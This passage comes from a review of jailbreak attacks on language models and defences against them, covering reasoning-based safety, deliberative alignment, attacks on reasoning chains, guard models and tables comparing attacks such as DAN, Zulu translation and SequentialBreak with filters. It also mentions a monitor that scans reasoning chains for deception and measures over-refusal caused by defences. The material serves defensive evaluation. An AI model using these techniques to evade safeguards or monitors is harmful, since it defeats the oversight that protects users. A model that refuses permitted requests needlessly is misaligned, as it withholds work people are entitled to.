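OpenAI used the method in its GPT-5 models. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

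*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift towards judging outputs, but proposes that a model should still refuse harmful requests and make its refusals constructive. This would keep refusals clear for users and make them easier for testers to recognise. However, the model would still have to recognise that a request is harmful, which is harder when the request is disguised as mathematics.

Yuan and colleagues did not test safe-completions on mathematical or logical disguises. The only evidence is indirect and comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-5 resisted these attacks better than GPT-4o mini. But GPT-5 was also more capable and had a filter in front of it, and set theory still worked on about half of the JailbreakBench requests. A fairer test would send the same encoded requests to the two matched models from OpenAI's experiment and have people judge how much harmful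 detail the replies contain. A yes-or-no judge could miss the benefit because it may count vague and detailed answers as equally successful attacks.

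## Attacks on written reasoning, and reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model writes a reasoning chain before it answers, so it can first restate a disguised request in plain language. Suppose a visitor gives the museum guide a puzzle whose solution contains tomorrow's quiz answers. The guide might write that the puzzle is a request for the answers, recall a rule against revealing them, and decline. But it writes this chain one token at a time after reading the visitor's message, so the message can steer the reasoning too.

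### Where a refusal forms

When a chat model has no reasoning chain, the opening words of its reply largely determine whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a reasoning model could decide whether to refuse before the chain begins, partway through it, or as it moves from the chain to the answer. A prompt can act at any of these points. It can disguise the request so that the model misreads it from the start, or affect how the chain opens, how long it runs and what it focuses on. It can also demand a form of answer that leads the model to depart from its own reasoning.

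A safe reasoning chain doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) used a guard model to label chains and answers separately on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, many with jailbreak wordings. Their averages for four open models imply that between 5% and 6% of replies had an unsafe answer after a safe chain, and about as many had a safe answer after an unsafe chain. Some of these mismatches may be labelling errors.

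Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning chain affects refusal by generating five chains for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and sampling five answers from every chain. If the chain determines whether the model refuses, answers from the same chain should agree even when answers to the same prompt differ. In all four open models tested, answers were more consistent when the chain was fixed. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost no variation remained.

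The team then looked at 32 prompts per model where the outcome clearly depended on the written reasoning. In a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused or complied. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. GPT-OSS-20B reached its outcome more gradually.

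Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found signs of the outcome even earlier, in each model's activations at the first token of the chain. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, a simple predictor trained on these activations ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time in four open models. The text of that first token was almost useless for prediction. Answers also rarely changed once the first fifth of the chain was fixed. Some chains (15% to 34%) switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

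These two results can be reconciled, because a predictor can be right about most prompts while the chain of thought still decides the close ones, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose close ones. Both papers suggest that, at least in small open models, the outcome is often nearly fixed before the model writes what looks like careful deliberation about safety.

### Deliberative alignment

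OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of training models to use their written reasoning for safety. In older methods, developers use written policies to decide which replies to reward, and the model must infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policies and how to reason about them.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, OpenAI puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompt, chain and answer. Because the chain refers to a policy that is no longer in the input, the model has to learn the policy's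 content to reproduce the chain.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies and the same reward model scores them against the policy. This teaches the model to use its chain of thought more effectively. OpenAI can produce the training data automatically from its policies and a categorised set of prompts, without people writing or labelling example replies.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who encodes a request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies it as asking for help to evade the police, checks the policy and declines. Ordinary safety training examples may not cover ciphers, but decoding puts the request into a form the policy does cover. This is the best argument that reasoning can reduce mismatched generalisation.

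OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning chain. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests: safe reply | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Harder harmful requests: safe reply | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Toxic conversations from real users: safe reply | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Standard harmless requests: answered | 91.0 | 93.0 |
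| Harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest): answered | 92.4 | 94.0 |

So o1 became safer without refusing more harmless requests. It also did better on four sets of jailbreaks, with a particularly large gain on StrongREJECT. OpenAI scored that test with goodness@0.1, which averages the safety scores of the replies to the most damaging tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. A model therefore can't score well by resisting only the weak ones.

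The comparison can't show how much of this improvement came from deliberative alignment. The o1 model also had different training in reasoning and learned to rank instructions by their source. In one test, developers told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and not to reveal the solution. o1 succeeded 95% of the time, against 33% for GPT-4o. Either change in training could have contributed to that result.

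In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the results but noted that the test jailbreaks had been designed for models that don't reason about policies, so new attacks on the chain of thought itself were to be expected. The post also argues that a model could detect most jailbreaks in circulation by examining the prompt and working out what the user is actually asking for.

### More time to think

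If reasoning helps a model resist attacks, more reasoning might help further. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini could think, without training them on the attacks.

The clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous rule. For example, the researchers gave the model a sum to solve and told it to ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it answer wrongly. The attack success rate usually fell towards zero with enough thinking. It sometimes rose first, apparently because a model with very little time to think couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. Longer thinking also helped against hostile text on web pages, and made the models steadily more resistant to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

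Longer thinking did little against an attacker who could adapt. Zaremba and colleagues gave a program up to 25 attempts to rewrite each harmful request, using feedback on its failures. The program succeeded within a few attempts however long the model thought. They attribute this mostly to ambiguity. The program often removed any sign of bad intent, and the model gave general information that its policy allowed but the judge counted as a successful attack. Past-tense rewording caused a similar problem. Combined with a prompt full of examples of compliance, it succeeded up to 25% of the time, and more thinking did not clearly help.

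Human attackers found o1-preview harder to beat when it thought for longer. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 working prompts for each level. The team then tried every prompt at the other four levels.

| Thinking level | Prompts from other levels that worked (%) | Average attempts per working prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36 | 11.0 |
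| 2 | 30 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19 | 22.6 |

With only 20 prompts per level, the differences in the middle of the table are too small to be meaningful. The gap between the lowest and highest levels is more convincing, but having to make twice as many attempts is only a modest obstacle for a determined attacker.

In open models too, longer reasoning helps more with following clear rules than with refusing harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with reasoning lengths of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. As the limit rose, the share of instructions hidden in documents that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every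 length. The prompts for the first task explicitly told the model not to follow the hidden instructions, whereas the model had to judge for itself which harmful requests to refuse.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose more generally that thinking helps only to the extent that the model's training data resemble the parts of the attacked input. Most of their evidence comes from images. Altered pictures designed to fool another chatbot also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the longest thinking that Zaremba and colleagues tested reduced this only to 39%.

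To test the idea, McDonald and colleagues told three related image models to ignore text in a picture while an attacker altered its pixels. The instruction made the attack considerably harder on the model with the most training on altered images, but gave no protection to the model with no such training. If the same holds for text, reasoning should help much more with a cipher the model reads well than with one it can barely follow. The image experiments are only indirect evidence for that.

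### Attacks aimed at the chain

Kuo and colleagues' 2025 attack on safety reasoning cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% across models including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, according to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that using long reasoning to dilute a model's attention to harm succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

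The developers don't seem to have responded publicly to either result, so it is unclear whether they have fixed these weaknesses. All of these models now have successors, and the rates shouldn't be applied to the newer models.

Zaremba and colleagues identified two related ways thinking time can fail. First, an attacker may get the model to think less than it should. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and developers can watch for it by looking for unusually short chains. Second, the model may get stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At every thinking level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of chains than on chains of typical length. Longer thinking can therefore help on average even though an unusually long chain is a warning sign. The comparison doesn't establish that length caused the failures, because difficult inputs may produce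 both long chains and mistakes.

These findings are central to a disagreement about whether reasoning makes models safer. OpenAI argues for deliberative alignment on the grounds that models make mistakes when they must respond at once, and that a chain of thought lets them recognise disguised requests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) argues instead that every step of reasoning is another opportunity for a prompt to make the model comply. Both can be true of the same model, since decoding a request helps the model recognise it, but reasoning at length about how to complete a task may also make the model more likely to complete it. This is another form of competing objectives.

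### Switching reasoning off

o1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Some open models can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights, which allows a fairer test. Latif, Dailey and colleagues ran this test on four sizes of Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), and Li and colleagues compared ten models from several developers. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were unsafe for the models with detailed figures.

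| Model | Experiment | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Li and colleagues | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Li and colleagues | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Li and colleagues | 7.0 | 13.3 |
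| GLM-4.5-Air | Li and colleagues | 14.9 | 9.1 |

Reasoning made every Qwen3 model somewhat less safe, although Latif and colleagues could not rule out chance for the 8B model. Their test and Li and colleagues' test used different prompts and judges, so figures are comparable only within a row. Li and colleagues report that reasoning tripled the attack success rate on Qwen3 32B, but they counted a reply as unsafe if either its reasoning or its answer was unsafe. The rate roughly doubled when only answers were counted.

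*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* found a much larger gap. Qwen3-8B scored 52.0% for safety with reasoning and 75.6% without it, while a small Pangu model scored 75.0% with reasoning and 99.8% without it. Reasoning lowered safety scores in the other experiments too, but the size of the effect depends on the test.

Li and colleagues found that reasoning did help some models resist jailbreak prompts, namely GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS-36B and both sizes of GPT-OSS. Differences in training may explain why it helps some models and not others. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, while Qwen3-8B learned to reason by imitating a larger model and had no reinforcement learning of its own. Training a model to reason mainly on mathematics and code does little to teach it to use its chain of thought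 to check whether it should help with a request.

Ri and colleagues complicate this explanation by also measuring over-refusal. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes, which were the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning made a difference, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi mostly became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. None of the four models improved on both measures. Part of GPT-OSS's apparent gain in safety may therefore be general caution, which contrasts with OpenAI's results for o1.

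Reasoning protected models more consistently when the attacker used a developer interface to write the beginning of the reply. Li and colleagues found that misleading text placed there raised average attack success by 41.4 percentage points with reasoning off and 34.6 with it on, compared with no more than 5 points when the text was in the user's message. With the strongest version of this attack, GPT-OSS-120B answered none of the harmful requests in AdvBench when reasoning was on and 35.2% when it was off. Reasoning evidently gave the model a chance to recover from the misleading opening. Among commercial models, such text had almost no effect on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but raised attack success on a preview of Gemini 3 Pro from 1.5% to 75.8%.

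### Training and reminders

Researchers have tried to make models use their chains of thought for safety, either by inserting reminders or by fine-tuning on safe reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested nine such defences on difficult harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives results, in per cent, for three of these defences on two models.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B: harmful answered | Qwen3-8B: harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless refused |
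|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| SafePath (short safety reminder) | 68.2 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| STAR-1 (1,000 examples of safety reasoning) | 41.0 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| ThinkSafe (the model's own safe reasoning) | 30.9 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 52.3 |

Each defence lowered the rate of either harmful answers or over-refusal and raised the other. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B much less safe, perhaps because the new examples displaced some of the model's existing safety training. ThinkSafe cut harmful answers from Qwen3-8B by 56 points but raised over-refusal by 39 points. That is an improvement if both errors matter equally, though a developer whose users rarely make harmful requests would probably disagree.

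With the reminders, the reasoning chains in almost every case switched less often between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help, so the models did not deliberate more. On Olmo and Phi, the switches that affected the answer became much rarer. A reminder seems to work mostly by starting the chain in a cautious direction, which the model then continues.

Latif and colleagues reward safe reasoning directly. For a harmful request, a judge grades the answer and the chain from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (complete harmful help), and the reward is

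*r* = 0.75 × (5 − *g*ₐ) / 4 + 0.25 × (5 − *g*ₜ) / 4,

where *g*ₐ is the grade for the answer and *g*ₜ the grade for the chain. A refusal after a fully harmful chain earns 0.75, and a refusal after a safe chain earns 1. For a harmless request, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is, which discourages over-refusal.

During training, the model has a system prompt with instructions to assess each request before answering, so that it produces enough safe replies to learn from. The team removes this prompt for testing. The method tries small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn higher rewards. With only 30 training prompts, it reduced unsafe output from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and largely preserved its mathematical ability. The same judge model graded both the training and the test, so the gain needs confirmation from another judge. Penalising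 harmful reasoning could also teach a model to leave the harmful part out of what it writes, which would make its written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

### Guard models that reason

A developer can also move the safety reasoning into a separate reasoning guard, a model that reads a policy and a message or reply, writes out how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B works this way and was one of the four guards whose votes Ri and colleagues used to label replies. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change the rules without retraining the guard. For example, the museum could add a rule about next week's quiz and apply it the same day.

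A guard only has to classify the text, so it should be less likely than the chat model it protects to be diverted into solving the visitor's puzzle. But it still reads text that the attacker wrote, so attacks on reasoning chains could in principle affect its chain too. It also has to recognise the disguised request, and if McDonald and colleagues are right, extra reasoning won't help much when the disguise is unfamiliar. Generating a chain for every message adds cost and delay, so an operator might use a faster classifier first and send only uncertain cases to the reasoning guard.

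### Hiding the chain

A user who can read the reasoning chain may get harmful information from it even when the final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues point out that longer chains increase this risk, because each token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real chains don't have a constant risk per token, and the measured effect was smaller. When the team judged only the chains, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, while the same increase barely affected the final answers.

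A visible chain can also help an attacker improve the next prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* notes that it may reveal the model's criteria for refusing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide the full chain for reasons like this, and ChatGPT shows a summary instead. Summaries can leak too, and OpenAI acknowledges that o1's summaries could also contain content that breaks its policies. The developer can still read a hidden chain. For o1, OpenAI built a monitor that searches chains and answers for signs of deception, and a similar monitor could look for signs of a jailbreak. Developers of open-weight models can't hide the chain, because whoever runs the model sees all of its output.

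Hiding the chain doesn't keep it secret from everyone, either. Wu and colleagues describe a public competition in which participants tried to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini. They succeeded at least ten times with each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That is a low rate, but other users can reuse a successful prompt. Models that use tools while reasoning may also take a harmful action before there is an answer to check. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a limit of 8,000. Preventing such actions requires checks on the tool calls themselves, whether or not users can see the chain.

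## Attacks and filters tested side by side

Reminders, guard models and safety reasoning act at different points between a user's message and the reply. Researchers have mostly tested them one at a time and under different conditions, so the published figures rarely show which defence is better or whether two work better together. A few newer studies test many attacks and defences under the same conditions.

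### Where a defence can act

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts jailbreak defences into three levels: screening or rewriting prompts, training and steering the model, and guarding the system around it. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) use six finer stages, starting with training. After the museum guide is trained, its developer can still intervene in four main places.

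An input guard reads the visitor's message first and blocks it if it looks harmful. No answer exists yet, so the guard has to recognise a disguised request from the disguise. The simplest input guard is a perplexity filter, which measures how badly a language model predicts the message:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability that the filter's model gives to each of the *n* tokens. Ordinary English scores low and a meaningless computed suffix scores high. A persona prompt in fluent English passes. A message in Zulu may fail whatever it asks, if the filter's model has read little Zulu.

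Input modification changes the message instead of blocking it. Self-reminders add an instruction to behave responsibly, in-context defence adds examples of refusals, and other methods add a string optimised automatically to discourage harmful replies. None of these needs a second model at run time. But the chat model still decides whether to comply, and the jailbreak prompt is designed to influence that decision.

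Steering changes the model's internal activations while it generates text, so only whoever runs the model can do it. Activations can carry information about a request that its wording hides, though Chua and colleagues found little such information for requests disguised as code.

An output guard checks the model's reply, usually together with the prompt, so disguising the request is not enough to get past it. The guard can still miss an answer spread through a story or a program. It can only check text the model has already generated, so an operator has to delay the reply or risk showing part of it before the guard flags it.

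### Nineteen attacks with fixed budgets

Luo and Han compared 19 attacks on six models, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and the HarmBench classifier as judge. Every attacker had black-box access and sent one message per attempt. They counted a request as a success if any attempt within the query budget worked, whichever version of the attack it used.

Similar attacks share a set number of attempts, so an attack with many versions gets fewer tries of each. The number is 5 for fixed personas and for instructions about the form of the answer, 15 for computed suffixes, 36 for translation and disguises, and 80 for prompts written by another language model. The plain request gets the same number of attempts as the attacks in each group. The table gives some of the success rates as percentages.

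| Attack | Attempts | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Persona: Developer Mode | 5 | 99 | 9 | 59 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Persona: DAN | 5 | 95 | 8 | 57 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Persona: AIM | 5 | 100 | 5 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules against refusal wording | 5 | 94 | 19 | 46 | 92 | 38 | 8 |
| Plain request | 36 | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
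| Translation into nine languages | 36 | 100 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguise as program code | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 24 |
| SequentialBreak (request placed within a larger task) | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Plain request | 80 | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 |
| ReNeLLM (request rewritten by another model) | 80 | 91 | 81 | 91 | 95 | 87 | 12 |

Fixed personas did worse than plain requests on the two newest models, much as they had on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Luo and Han think developers have trained these models against the well-known characters. The comparison did not include characters written for a single request.

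Translation also scored below the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which is harder to explain. GPT-4o answered 8% of the plain requests within 36 attempts, so it should have answered at least a few of them in one of nine languages. Akinode and colleagues did get harmful replies from GPT-4o in African languages. The translation attack comes from Deng and colleagues, who added an English role-play prompt in some tests. If Luo and Han kept that prompt, the models may have been refusing the role-play rather than the translation. GPT-4o's 0% score on the translation attack is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in every language.

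Disguises that change the task worked best. SequentialBreak succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but the Claude result took twelve rounds, each trying all three versions of the attack once. A single round succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-4o and about 16% of requests to Claude.

### Defences one at a time

For the defence tests, Luo and Han kept five attacks: rules against refusal wording, a computed suffix called DSN, a template combined with another computed suffix, SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM. They left out personas because these no longer worked on advanced models, and translation because SequentialBreak did better in the same group. The results therefore don't directly show how well the defences work against persona or translation attacks.

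They summarise each defence by the average relative cut in attack success,

cut = average over attacks of (*before* − *after*) / *before*.

Cuts are relative, so a fall in an attack's success rate from 90% to 45% counts as a cut of 50%. The targets were Vicuna and GPT-3.5, chosen because attacks on them nearly always work, which leaves room for a defence to show an effect. One column of the table gives the average cut across the two models, and the others give the success rates that remained on GPT-3.5, all in per cent.

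| Defence | Average cut | Rules against refusal wording | DSN suffix | Template with suffix | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Self-reminder | 18.1 | 69 | 3 | 96 | 98 | 94 |
| Perplexity filter | 19.2 | 92 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Prompt Guard 2 on the prompt | 54.0 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 59 | 96 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the prompt | 70.1 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 30 | 64 |
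| WildGuard on the prompt | 79.9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 26 | 72 |
| Llama Guard 3 on the reply | 67.0 | 3 | 17 | 4 | 97 | 41 |
| Strongest recommended combination | 97.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Self-reminders cut attack success by about 18% on average, but individual results were far from that average. On GPT-3.5, the reminder stopped nearly all the DSN attacks but almost none of the disguised requests. Two optimised strings each cut attack success by only about 2%, and one of them lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 16%.

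The perplexity filter caught the DSN suffix and let through everything written in readable English, as expected from its formula. It also let through the other computed suffix, perhaps because the long readable template around it kept the prompt's overall perplexity low.

Guard models did much better, but each largely failed against at least one attack. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, stopped every prompt from two kinds of attack but had no effect on ReNeLLM, which uses another model to write new prompts. This is what we would expect from a guard that has learned to recognise known attacks. Llama Guard 3 missed almost all SequentialBreak attacks when it read the replies, but it more than halved ReNeLLM's success rate.

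### Combining the stages

Combining filters helps because they miss different attacks. The strongest combination that Luo and Han recommend runs Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the prompt, adds a self-reminder, and then runs three more guard models on the reply. Any one of the guards can block the exchange. This combination cut attack success by 97.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 7% of the time on either model.

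The five guards have 43 billion parameters in total, about six times as many as Vicuna, and they added 2.2 seconds to an average reply. A smaller pair, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard checking the prompt, has 7 billion parameters and cut attack success by 86.7%. Most of the attacks they missed came from ReNeLLM, which still worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-3.5.

Defences also made ordinary answers worse. Luo and Han measured this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. The strongest combination lowered the defended models' win rate by 9.2%, and the light pair by 9.6%. Most of the loss probably comes from blocked messages. An output guard does not change the replies it lets through, but applying WildGuard to replies still lowered GPT-4o's score from 80.2 to 72.6. Llama 3's score barely moved, perhaps because the model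 already declined the instructions that WildGuard blocks.

The researchers then repeated the test on two newer small models with 200 requests from HarmBench. They also sent 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. The table gives percentages, and the last row shows over-refusal caused by the defences.

| | GPT-5.4-mini: no defence | Strongest combination | Light pair | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: no defence | Strongest combination | Light pair |
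|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against refusal wording | 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DSN suffix | 2 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Template with suffix | 74 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| SequentialBreak | 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 16.5 | 14 |
| ReNeLLM | 52 | 0 | 21.5 | 92 | 0 | 57 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts blocked | 0 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

The strongest combination carried over well, with relative cuts of 100% and 96.3%. It blocked about 8% of the 250 borderline harmless prompts in XSTest. Luo and Han describe the blocked prompts as extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card, and note that AlpacaEval scores hardly changed. The light pair blocked only three of the XSTest prompts but lowered AlpacaEval scores by 6% and 10%, more than the strongest combination did. A developer who checked only XSTest would therefore choose the light pair, even though it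 does more harm to everyday answers.

Averaging relative cuts can also mislead. On GPT-5.4-mini, a third combination let through at most 1% of requests under any attack, while the light pair let through 21.5% of requests rewritten by ReNeLLM. Yet their average cuts were similar, at 92.3% and 90.4%. The average gives a fall from 2% to 0.5% the same weight as a fall from 74% to 0%, so the worst remaining rate is more useful.

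Luo and Han chose attacks for their success on undefended models and did not adapt any of them to the guards being tested. The attacker also had only one message per attempt, whereas real users can build up to a request. In 2024 the data company Scale reported that human attackers using several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time.

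The choice of models also limits the results. In pilot runs, the attacks almost never succeeded on the most advanced commercial models, so the researchers used weaker ones with reasoning switched off. Their judge's verdicts matched human labels on 82% of undefended replies and 90% of defended ones, in a sample that deliberately included doubtful cases. The researchers combined only the best defences from each stage, so a combination of individually weaker defences may work better.

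### An earlier comparison

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised its question categories, and the plain questions, without any attack, already succeeded 42% of the time on average. The absolute success rates are therefore poor evidence of danger, but the changes under each defence are still informative.

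Personas again worked very well on some models and worse than the plain questions on others. The AIM persona succeeded on all the questions to DeepSeek-V3 and 62% of those to GPT-4, but on none to Llama 3, where the plain questions succeeded 39% of the time. Translation into Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but averaged only 30% across the nine models, less than the plain questions, because most of the smaller models were bad at Zulu.

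The team then added eight defences, first singly and then all together. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM persona | 62 | 54 | 62 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Zulu | 30 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 24 | 4 |
| GCG (computed suffix) | 57 | 51 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| PAIR (second model revises the request) | 64 | 57 | 64 | 56 | 33 | 16 |
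| DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | 63 | 55 | 63 | 57 | 41 | 36 |

The results agree with Luo and Han's where the two overlap. Reminders helped a little against every attack, and Prompt Guard stopped familiar templates completely but hardly affected newly written prompts. Chu and colleagues conclude that prompts built from a fixed set of known examples are easy to detect because they look alike, while varied prompts in natural language are not.

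The perplexity filter's success with Zulu shouldn't count as a defence against translation, because the filter would probably also reject a Zulu speaker's question about opening hours. Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks got past each filter and how often they succeeded, but not how many harmless messages were blocked. That number could be large with eight defences running at once.

### The same attack on a differently prepared model

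These comparisons mostly test a model as its developer supplies it, but an operator usually gives the model a role in the system prompt and may train it further. Either change can affect how well the model resists a jailbreak prompt, even when the operator isn't thinking about safety.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks against seven open models with no system prompt. They then resent the prompts with system prompts describing ordinary personality traits, such as being conscientious or outgoing. Plain requests never succeeded under any system prompt. But the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious character. Another attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 54% with no system prompt to 2% with one of the personalities.

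In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities raised the success rate. Chance alone could produce this count, so it doesn't show that models are safest without a system prompt. If the six conditions were equally likely to have the highest success rate, a personality would rank highest five times in six, or in 17.5 of 21 combinations. The main finding is the size of the individual changes, since a jump from 2% to 58% on about 50 requests is far too big to be chance.

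No personality was safe in general. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious character raised one attack's success rate by 56 points, but raised the other two by only 4 and 0 points. Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. In one test, the attack succeeded 14% of the time without a system prompt, 64% when the model was asked to act as a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it was asked to act as a performance engineer. Wording also mattered. On Llama 2 13B, paraphrases of each personality description had average success rates 6 to 17 points higher than the original.

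Park and colleagues suggest reporting how much the success rate varies, using

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rate across system prompts).

Without a system prompt, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B looked almost equally vulnerable to one attack, with success rates of 88% and 90%. Their stability scores differed more, at 0.88 and 0.62, because some personalities cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate to about half. The score depends on which system prompts the tester picks, and five personality traits don't represent the range of prompts operators write. A museum can take the simpler step of testing its guide with its own system prompt.

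A single success rate can be a poor measure of an attack, as tests of the "template with suffix" in the tables above show. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published this attack in 2024. On Llama 2 7B, Luo and Han measured a success rate of 2%, Park and colleagues measured 2% or 58% depending on the system prompt, and Chu and colleagues measured 88%. Luo and Han reused a published suffix, while Chu and colleagues used easier questions and allowed up to 50 changes to the prompt for each one.

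Further training is the other common change. In *Objective Matters* (2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless material such as school mathematics, then tried five handwritten jailbreaks, including DAN, role-play and translation into Zulu. They compared six training objectives, which determine what the model is rewarded for. The objectives differed little in safety after 50,000 tokens of training but diverged after 200,000 or more. Vulnerability to DAN rose most steeply under ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

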